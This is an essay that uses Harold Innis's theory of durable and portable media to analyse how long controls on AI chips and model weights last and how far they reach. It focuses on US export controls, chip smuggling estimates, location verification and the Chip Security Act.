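# Innis's Time-Biased and Space-Biased Media and the Durability of Controls on AI Compute and Model Weights

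## Innis's heavy and light media, and what AI chips and model weights are

Harold Innis (1894–1952) was a Canadian political economist who argued, late in his life, that the materials a society writes on affect how long its institutions last and how much territory it can govern. Heavy, durable materials such as stone and clay preserve knowledge for a long time, while light ones such as papyrus and paper make it easier to send over long distances. Innis drew his examples mostly from the ancient Near East, Greece, Rome and Europe, and he wrote nothing about artificial intelligence.

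Governments that want to control AI face a physical contrast much like the one Innis drew between heavy and light media. The hardware that produces AI systems fills large buildings, draws as much electricity as a city and stays where its owners put it. The finished AI model is a computer file that anyone who holds it can copy within hours. A rule can act on the hardware or on the file, and it is unclear which kind of rule lasts longer or reaches further beyond the borders of the country that made it. Innis's distinction helps frame the problem, but an object's weight is a weaker guide to the answer than one might expect.

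### Innis and the bias of communication

Innis taught at the University of Toronto and made his name with histories of Canada's export trades, including furs, fish and timber. Studying pulp and paper led him to newspapers, and then to communication in general. In *The Tyranny of Now* (The New Atlantis, 2025), Nicholas Carr recounts how Innis baffled his audience when he presented this new work to the Royal Society of Canada in 1947. Innis became more widely recognized after his death, with help from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who described one of his own books as a footnote to Innis.

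Innis (1949) wrote in *The Bias of Communication* that a heavy, durable medium that is hard to transport is better at spreading knowledge over time than over space, while a light medium that is easy to transport is better at spreading it over space than over time. Stone is therefore a time-biased medium and papyrus a space-biased one. "Bias" here describes a whole culture, because a society that relies on one medium for long enough organises itself around what that medium does well and neglects the rest. Carr's examples are a gravestone, which visitors to the cemetery can read for centuries, and a newspaper, which reaches a whole region in the morning and is thrown away by evening. He adds that Innis treated the two biases as ends of a continuum, since people can haul a stone and archive a newspaper.

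A year later, in *Empire and Communications*, Innis (1950) argued that the distinction had political consequences. Durable media, in which he included parchment, clay and stone, favour decentralisation and hierarchical institutions, while light media favour centralisation and less hierarchical government. If written orders are easy to transport, a capital can run a distant province by letter. Rules carved on a temple wall reach only the people who come to the temple, but they continue to bind later generations there.

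Innis also called a group's control over what other people can know a "monopoly of knowledge". A group gains this control by commanding a medium or the skill needed to use it. Priests had such a monopoly when only they could read a difficult script, and so did medieval monasteries with their parchment books. In Innis's account, a monopoly leads to a rival medium, which tends to appear at the margins, where the monopolists are weak. The alphabet came from the fringes of Egypt and Babylonia, and printing came from Germany, where the guilds of copyists had less influence than in France.

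### Egypt, from stone to papyrus

Egypt is the case Innis worked out most fully. Farming there depended on the flood of the Nile, which meant that it depended on somebody who could predict the flood and organise the work around it. A calendar gave that person authority, and an absolute monarchy came to control the whole valley. Control of the land left the monarchy with a problem of time, namely how its authority would survive the death of a king. Its solution was largely a matter of stone. Mummification and the pyramids presented the king as immortal. Pictures on tomb walls developed into hieroglyphs, and the written word in the tomb made the king's spoken command permanent. By the age of the great pyramids, which Innis put at about 2850 BC, private property had disappeared and all arable land belonged to the crown. (Innis took his dates from the Egyptologist Alexandre Moret, and scholars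 have since moved many of them.)

Papyrus had existed for centuries before it mattered much politically. The plant grew in the Nile delta, and workers made the writing material near the marshes. They cut the green stems into strips, laid one layer across another, hammered the two together for about two hours and joined the dried sheets into rolls. The rolls were light enough to carry anywhere. Scribes using a rush brush could slur and abbreviate the upright, carefully formed signs that carvers cut, and this quick handwriting developed into the script called hieratic.

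Royal authority began to decline after about 2540 BC. Innis connected the decline with competition from papyrus and from a rival calendar. The priests had probably discovered the solar year, which corrected errors in the older reckoning. The king's status fell from Great God to son of Ra, the sun god. After about 2000 BC, ordinary Egyptians gained religious and political rights that had once belonged to the court, and the central administration employed a large number of scribes, who collected rents and tribute and kept accounts that colleagues elsewhere could read. The scribes did no manual work and, according to one text that Innis quotes, paid no taxes.

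According to Innis, the change put Egyptian society under enormous strain and left it open to attack. The Hyksos, invaders with better weapons, held the country from 1660 to 1580 BC. The Egyptians recovered, adopted the horse and the light chariot, drove the Hyksos out and built an empire that reached the Euphrates, but it did not last. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to unite Egyptians and foreigners in the empire under a single religion, the worship of the solar disc, but the established priesthood defeated him.

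Innis's explanation of that defeat complicates the simple picture of light media and wide rule. The priests and scribes had built a new monopoly on the papyrus roll. The roll was easy to carry, but few people could read it, because the script took years to learn and those who had mastered it had no reason to simplify it. Access to writing was now limited by skill rather than by the material. A light medium therefore supported a conservative religious class, with its interest in continuity, and helped to frustrate an empire.

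Innis wrote that the political upheaval in Egypt "coincides" with the shift to papyrus, and he often qualified his account with "probably" and "possibly". He also named other causes, including the calendar, the river and the chariot. The case shows how a change of medium could weaken one set of rulers and strengthen another, but it cannot show that the medium was the main cause. Innis himself called it presumptuous to suggest that writing had determined the course of civilisations.

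### Clay, Hammurabi and the balance between media

The Sumerians of southern Mesopotamia wrote on clay. Scribes had to press a reed stylus into a damp tablet quickly, before it dried, which favoured short wedge-shaped strokes over drawn pictures. Sun-dried tablets were easy to alter, so people who wanted a reliable record baked them. Innis judged baked clay admirable for keeping records over long periods but poor for communication over large areas. Clay discouraged a single state, and Innis linked it to Sumer's division into small city states, where each temple kept its own accounts, trained its own scribes and housed its own courts. The cities still traded and corresponded, which required common signs, so clay also encouraged a standard script.

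Clay was again only one of the causes. Innis noted that the Tigris and Euphrates required less prediction and less unified control than the Nile, so Sumer might well have remained divided whatever its scribes wrote on. The evidence is also biased. Clay and stone survive in the ground while papyrus mostly rots, so historians know disproportionately more about the users of durable media.

Some of Innis's own examples fit poorly with his claim that durable media lead to decentralisation. When Hammurabi of Babylon united Mesopotamia, he gave it one capital, one calendar, one official language and one body of written law. According to the 1949 essay, this type of centralised monarchy favoured writing on stone, particularly for laws meant to create uniformity across a vast empire. Stone, the heaviest medium, was therefore used for central rule over a wide territory, a role Innis assigned to light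 media. Egypt under the pyramid builders also used stone and was intensely centralised. Innis's claim rests mostly on the Sumerians' use of clay.

One can defend part of it. A stone text may fix what the law is, while officials, soldiers and lighter documents carry it to the provinces. But then the law's reach comes from those people and documents, and anyone who judges that reach by the weight of the medium alone will get it wrong.

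Innis argued in *Empire and Communications* that large states have to manage both space and time, and that they have tended to flourish when the bias of one medium offsets the bias of another. His model was Rome, where papyrus from Egypt let officials administer an enormous area, but the bureaucracy never solved the problem of succession and continuity. The Christian church, which kept its scriptures in durable parchment books, supplied that continuity once it had the emperors' support. Assyria and Persia, by contrast, organised vast territories but failed against the older religious centres of Babylonia and Egypt. Chris Chesher, a later reader of Innis, considers this balance central to the theory and treats it as a test for comparing whole civilisations.

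### Chips, training and weights

An AI chip is a processor that performs many operations at once and is designed for the arithmetic AI systems need, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally developed to draw images. Researchers began using GPUs to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012, and the systems have grown since. A cluster is a group of chips, often thousands, linked by fast cables so that they can work on a single problem. Clusters sit in data centres, which supply electricity and cooling.

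Most current AI consists of neural networks. A neural network is a very long chain of simple calculations containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are close to random when training starts. To train a language model, a program takes a passage of text, has the network predict the next word, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Data, algorithms and human skill also matter, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the most general and capable models tend to be those trained with the most compute.

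When training ends, the developer has a file of weights that contains everything the model has learned. In a step called inference, a computer loads the weights and runs a user's question through them, leaving them unchanged. The developer can host the model, keeping the file on its own machines and letting customers send questions over the network, or publish the file as an open-weight model that anyone may download, run and modify.

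In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. By either estimate, training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of times as many chips as running it. Barnett also puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

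A single running copy, however, serves few people. A popular model needs thousands of chips to answer its users, and inference uses more of the world's AI computing than training does. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate that inference made up 90% of the company's AI workload. Someone with a weight file and a rack of chips can use the model for their own ends, which may be all that a laboratory or a criminal group wants, but offering it to a whole country still takes a data centre. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to free tools that run compressed versions of smaller models on ordinary consumer machines, without a cloud company.

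### Where the hardware is

Analysts count AI hardware in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak performance of a single H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity was 17.1 million units and had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where chips end up. Its October 2026 estimate, listed in *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used an older dataset, built from records of individual machines, which gave the United States roughly three quarters and China about 15%. That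 dataset covered only 10–20% of world capacity, so its exact shares deserve little weight, but the two methods agree on the ranking and roughly on the size of the American lead.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI counts Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as together holding 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That figure excludes smuggled chips and measures who owns the hardware, whereas the 10% measures where the hardware ended up. Neither number measures who uses it, because customers can rent many of these machines remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out. Most governments can only rent, often from abroad. Gomes cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in which just 39 countries host public cloud computing regions,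 30 of them with GPUs.

Individual data centers have become very large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first as of November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is second, with about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The order of the top two is uncertain because Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Epoch ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should exceed 2,200 megawatts in 2028.

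### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes, made the standard case for why a government concerned with what models do would regulate chips. They argued that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models.

Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster needs a building that can cover several football fields, heavy cooling equipment and a power connection that somebody must apply for. A 2024 example was an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that drew more than 25 megawatts, and New Carlisle now has about forty times that capacity. Epoch AI compiles its ranking from satellite pictures, building permits and company statements, and often works out a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. But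 owners could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and a photograph of a building does not show which models run there. Sites below 100 megawatts are also harder to find, and together they add up to a good deal of computing power.

Excludability means that the holder of a chip can stop other people from using it. Anyone who wants to run a computation must own chips or rent time on them, and whoever physically holds the chips controls their network cable and power supply. An intruder may break in remotely, but the owner can disconnect them after discovering the breach. Chips are also rival goods, meaning that one user's calculation occupies capacity that nobody else can use at that moment. By contrast, once a file has left its owner's hands, every recipient can make more copies at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not affect those copies.

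Quantifiability is the most mundane of the four. An inspector can count chips, and each model of chip has a published speed, memory size and connection bandwidth, so the inspector can calculate what a cluster could train in a given number of weeks. Human talent can't be measured this way, which is one reason, along with civil liberties, that Sastry and colleagues think it is a poor target for regulation.

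The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country cut off from them cannot quickly build its own. Chip design is somewhat less concentrated than it was. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the data-centre GPU market at over 90%, while Stanford HAI puts its share of total AI compute at over 60%, with much of the rest coming from Google and Amazon. The measures differ, since Google and Amazon mostly supply AI chips that are not GPUs, but a regulator who spoke only to Nvidia would now miss a large share of AI compute.

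The 2024 paper also scores each ingredient of AI on these properties. Compute rates high on all four. A trained model rates low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability, but high on concentration, presumably because so few companies can produce a leading one. These scores are the paper's judgements, not measurements. Before a model's release, only a handful of firms hold its weights, which is a point in favour of controls on weights. The contrast between physical hardware and easily copied files tends to obscure this.

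### Stone, papyrus and two questions

By Innis's definitions, clusters resemble stone and weights resemble papyrus. A gigawatt data centre stays on its site, where satellites can see it and the local government has power over it, while a terabyte of weights can cross any border with an internet connection. This comparison is an inference from Innis's definitions, not something he proposed, and it has obvious weak points, including that a chip carries no message and wears out sooner than a well-kept file. As a first guess, it implies that controls on hardware should hold well wherever a government can reach the machines or the factories that supply them, and that controls on weights should fail soon after the first copy leaks.

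Innis's cases also suggest how that guess could be wrong. In Egypt, only a small class could read the portable rolls, so it kept its power long after the medium had become light. Model weights also travel easily but do nothing without chips, so a control on chips may restrain the use of a file that no one can recall. Hammurabi's administration carried his laws across Mesopotamia, and a control on a heavy object may likewise reach far if enough officials, allies and suppliers enforce it.

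Two questions apply to any control on AI chips or model weights. The first is how long the control keeps constraining the activity its makers wanted to constrain, which is different from how long the controlled object lasts or how long the rule formally remains in effect. Innis gives the ancient example of the kings of Pergamum, in Asia Minor, who built up their library on parchment when export prohibitions cut them off from Egyptian papyrus. The ban may have worked if its aim was to keep papyrus in Egypt, but it failed if its aim was to prevent a rival library, because it did not cover parchment.

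The other question is how far the control reaches. An authority has to find what it wants to control and be able to act on it, at home and abroad, and it may be able to find something without being able to act on it. Epoch AI has estimated that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but an American official who reads that estimate has no means of switching the data centre off. Washington can act on the chips and the machines that make them before they reach China. It has been trying to do so since October 2022, which gives its rules on shipping AI chips the longest record of any hardware control on AI.

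## United States controls on shipping AI chips

Under American export controls, a company needs a license to send a listed product to a listed destination, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse to grant one. The United States had already used such rules against particular Chinese firms, including Huawei in 2019, and against sales of chipmaking machines. In October 2022, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts, the Commerce Department extended them to all advanced chips with certain technical characteristics. The purpose was to deny China the hardware to develop advanced AI.

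### Where officials drew the line

Officials had to define an AI chip by measurements, because similar processors also draw graphics and run scientific simulations. The 2022 rule covered a chip if both its calculating power and the speed of its links to other chips exceeded set limits. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and the H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and limited calculating power alone, both in total and relative to the chip's area, which brought the A800 and H800 under the ban. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less calculating power and stayed below the new limits.

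At this stage, the rule worked more like a heavy tax on computing power than a ban. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the following spring, but counts them as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent, more than three times the $25,000 or so that an actual H100 costs in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases. The comparison somewhat overstates the penalty, because H100-equivalents measure calculating speed, while the H20 also had plenty of fast memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model.

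In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20 too. It lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted H20 imports. Washington later allowed case-by-case sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained banned.

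Few of the H200s seem to have reached their buyers. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), which relays the report, adds that several big Chinese internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. By December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, although it earned $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from less advanced chips in China. So for part of this period the Chinese government, not the American one, was holding back the legal trade. Judging the American control by how few advanced chips enter China legally would therefore overstate its effect.

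### Chinese buyers outside China

A ban on shipping AI chips to China achieves little if a Chinese company can take delivery in Malaysia. Since November 2023, sellers have therefore needed a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, Russia or another country on a US restricted list, wherever the buyer itself is. This parent-company test bases the control on ownership instead of location.

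In 2025 the test's status became unclear. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, completed that January, had rearranged the existing licence requirements and moved some to a different part of the regulations. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule but issued no formal replacement. Lawyers at distributors and server makers began to ask whether the older requirements still applied. Meanwhile, Chinese technology companies had set up subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and elsewhere in the region, and some of these subsidiaries bought advanced chips.

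On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. BIS responded two days later, on a Sunday, with guidance that sellers "must continue to obtain an export license" for such customers. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS maintains that it has enforced the parent-company test continuously since 2023, which would leave past sellers liable for unlicensed sales. Some administration officials privately believed that the administration's own decisions had opened a gap.

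As BIS reads it, the law never lapsed. But a licence requirement works only if people apply for licences, and if distributors believed in good faith that they no longer had to, the control did not restrict their sales, even if it was still in force. The heavy hardware was as governable as before, but the officials, paperwork and common understanding around it had weakened, much as Hammurabi's stone laws would have if his governors had stopped reading them out.

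### How a two-tonne computer gets to China

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed reports of smuggling partly by arguing that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems "is nearly two tonnes" and so could not be carried away in a backpack. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) presents the two statements together.

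In his first answer, Huang treated a machine that is hard to carry as one that is hard to ship. A working cluster is immovable in practice, but it arrives as separate servers in crates, which are ordinary cargo until someone installs them. A server that holds eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, and freight companies move two-tonne loads every day.

The way companies sell chips also makes diversion easier, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who is interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). American firms design most of the AI chips sold abroad but have them made elsewhere, so the chips may never pass through an American port. A chip may go from the designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. This explanation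 fits the prosecutions described in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), which finds the same shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases brought since 2025.

The largest of the server cases concerns Super Micro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 federal agents arrested one of its co-founders and two colleagues. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing by the British research institute BISI, prosecutors allege that in 2024 and 2025 the three diverted servers to China through Taiwan and south-east Asian intermediaries, faked documents and set out dummy equipment for auditors to find. The alleged sales total $2.5 billion. In the indictment, prosecutors state outright only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest they believe at least half of the total did. Days after the arrests,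 agents detained three more people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. The accused had allegedly signed certificates that the servers were not going to China.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in south-east Asia, with $4.6 billion of purchases from 2022 to 2025. The purchases included at least 136,000 GPUs, but an Nvidia inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert the technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the inventory doesn't show where the other 50,000 or so GPUs went.

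American law has little force once the hardware is inside China. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that Washington has banned, so dealers can advertise them. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024. The Financial Times found that dealers sold over $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips, including the top-end B200, between April and July 2025, while the H20 was under restriction, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

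### Estimating what nobody caught

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, close to Epoch AI's median of 466,000. Epoch AI puts the chips' total computing power at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The total exceeds the chip count because many of the chips were newer and faster than an H100. The range is wide because investigators can count only the smuggling they have found. Feldgoise compares the trade to an iceberg. If investigators have found 100,000 chips, the true total is 200,000 if half the trade is hidden and a million if nine-tenths is.

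Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the smuggling route. On the export side, it listed every public allegation, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected cases. It assumed a median detection rate of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. It based this rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, reasoning that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The resulting median estimate for the export side is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

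The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one handles in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. Epoch AI took most of this method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank in Washington. CNAS had searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Where sellers mentioned stock, they claimed an average of around 1,200 GPUs per listing for complete servers and 400 for loose cards, which implied some 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Its own estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's median estimate using this method is about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

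The overlap between the two results is somewhat reassuring, but less than it appears. The export-side result depends heavily on the allegations involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. Neither allegation has been tested at trial, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. Agreement with other published estimates is not independent confirmation, because the newsletter ChinaTalk reached 452,000 H100-equivalents by projecting the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI's dealer model is derived from the CNAS model.

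Customs records are a better check because they don't depend on indictments or dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a sign that goods left Malaysia under another description. A gap this large on this route supports the view that smuggling was a substantial business, although mismatches in trade statistics can have innocent causes.

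Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025 and about 3% of the world's. At the top of its range, they would make up most of China's computing power. Even with smuggled chips included, China had only around 9% of the world's total by the same estimates. Smuggling has seriously weakened the control, but the control may still have kept Chinese companies well below the amount of computing power they would otherwise have bought. The size of that shortfall is unknown because nobody knows how much they would have bought without the control.

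### What wears the control out

The control has changed direction most often for political reasons. Within four years Washington banned some chips, tightened the ban, restricted the H20, released it three months later and opened a route for the H200. The arguments inside the United States are as much about commerce as about security. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed an earlier restriction, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill. A change of policy can also undo a lot of enforcement at once. A few approvals could let the 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong cross the border legally. Because an H200 has about the same peak calculating speed as an H100, those chips hold nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in two years.

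Chinese production would weaken the control more permanently, because a licence for American chips doesn't cover a Chinese substitute. The kings of Pergamum similarly turned to parchment when they could not get papyrus. So far the substitute has been limited. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories can still make large numbers of processors on older equipment, but they are short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Some of Huawei's supply was not Chinese-made. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that the company obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

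Any restriction on chip imports, whichever government imposes it, gives Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The control on finished chips therefore depends on also controlling the machines that make them. If China learned to build those machines, the chip ban could stay in force for decades while constraining China very little.

The ageing of hardware helps the side trying to enforce the ban, because chips already smuggled shrink relative to each new year's sales. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose one year's sales total 100 units of computing power and smugglers bring 10 of those units into China, or 10% of sales. At that growth rate, sales reach 250 units the next year and 625 the year after, so the same smuggled chips, still running, equal 4% and then 1.6%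 of annual sales.

The smuggled chips' share shrinks at the same rate whether the comparison is with new sales or with all the chips ever sold. If growth has been steady for a long time, all the chips ever sold add up to about 1.67 times the latest year's sales. The 10 smuggled units are then 6% of that total in the first year, 2.4% in the second and just under 1% in the third.

Smuggled chips cannot be copied as leaked weights can. If a government fails to enforce its controls for a year and then enforces them properly, the chips smuggled in that year will make up a shrinking share of total computing power. This makes the failure matter less each year if the government's aim is to keep a lead, but it helps little if the aim is to prevent a particular use, such as designing a weapon. The 660,000 smuggled units in Epoch AI's estimate were comparable to everything that xAI, a leading American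 laboratory, had at the end of 2025. The owners of the smuggled chips can in principle train whatever xAI could have trained on such a stock then, for as long as the chips work.

By the same arithmetic, a year in which no chips got through would count for little two years later, because nearly all the world's computing power would be newer than that. Enforcers therefore have to make the ban work again for every new generation of chips. Smuggling has so far kept up with the market. By Epoch AI's median estimates, smugglers moved about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, a threefold rise, while sales grew 2.5-fold. These estimates are very uncertain, and the H20 restriction raised demand in 2025.

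Over the same two years, the number of chips smuggled rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. The rest of the increase in smuggled computing power came from the switch to faster chips. Each generation packs more computing power into a crate, so smugglers can get more of it past customs in each shipment. In Innis's terms, the hardware is becoming a lighter medium, although the buildings that house it are getting heavier.

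### Finding a chip by timing its reply

BIS has mostly looked for diverted chips through trade data, intelligence, tips, voluntary disclosures by companies, and visits to customers abroad. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports that American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments. Location verification, a more ambitious proposal, would require periodic confirmation that an exported chip is still where its owner said it would be.

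CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five ways of doing this:

- Inspectors visit the data centre and check the chips in person.
- The owner posts chips to an inspector.
- The owner shows them to an inspector over video.
- Software keeps an inventory of the machines in a customer's data centres.
- A geolocation mechanism works out where the chip is from satellite signals, from the networks it connects to, or from the time it takes to answer a message.

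The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only inspection in person and the timed message, which they call ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. The rest were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Satellite positioning signals, for example, are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes. An owner could also stage a video or generate it with AI.

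A ping works as follows. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. The server measures how long this took. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres in all, out and back, so the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, which means that the chip is usually a good deal closer. (A radio link through air could in theory stretch the limit to 1,500 kilometres, the distance set by the speed of light itself.)

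A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. Making it look nearer would require a signal faster than light, or a copy of its secret key in another machine close to the server. The method can therefore prove that a chip is within a certain distance of the server, but not exactly where it is. How useful this is depends on the server's distance from China. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore is enough to show that a chip is not in China. Taiwan is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at the narrowest point, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within about 1.3 milliseconds to show the same thing.

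The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated how many diverted chips the two acceptable methods, physical inspection and pinging, would each be expected to find per dollar. Pinging found at least as many per dollar in every scenario. Sending a message costs almost nothing once the system exists, while each inspection requires people and travel, and pinging's advantage grows with the number of chips. In an earlier study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also judged the method promising. IAPS thought a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

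The simulations show which method costs less per chip found, but not how much smuggling either would prevent, and Feldgoise calls the deterrent effect unknowable. CSET also criticizes the debate for paying too little attention to the shortcomings of these mechanisms. One is that a chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method therefore shows little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers divert them. It would provide no information about unplugged H200s in Hong Kong. A smuggled chip that its new owner keeps off the internet would stop responding, just as a broken one would.

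A missing response is still reason to investigate, so CSET wants inspectors to follow up on the ping results. Using both methods makes up for the weaknesses of each reasonably well. Dummy servers like those in the Super Micro allegations might deceive an auditor, but they lack the secret keys needed to answer a ping. CSET would first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, then have BIS decide on a requirement after a trial period. It also recommends that one body track where each chip should be, even as it changes hands, and that a third party certified by BIS run the ping servers, because a chip seller has a commercial interest in not discovering that its customers are smugglers.

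### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a bill in May 2025 that would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to make location verification compulsory for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026, by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

Under the March version, after a year, any covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism". The Commerce Department would choose what qualifies, which could be a ping or a periodic audit at the customer's site. Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in an approved place, or when somebody appears to have tampered with it. The department would also study stronger mechanisms for up to two years and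 could then take two more to require them. Rehman (2026) compares the two texts in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and points out that better protection might therefore arrive four years after the law. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", since an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. A further revision before the US House of Representatives (2026), dated 28 June, weakened the reporting duty, so that the final rule "may include" one.

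These delays matter with 2.5-fold growth. After four years, the chips sold before the stronger mechanisms arrived would be a small part of the world's computing power, but much of the period the law was written for would also have passed. By then smugglers would have had several new generations of hardware to smuggle.

Chipmakers opposed the bill from the start. In March, three weeks before the committee's version appeared, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, said it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips (SIA, 2026). It said that rushing them into law could damage trust in American products. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that hackers might exploit the tracking function to attack the systems that depend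 on the chips. Nvidia has said it wants no back doors, kill switches or spyware in its products.

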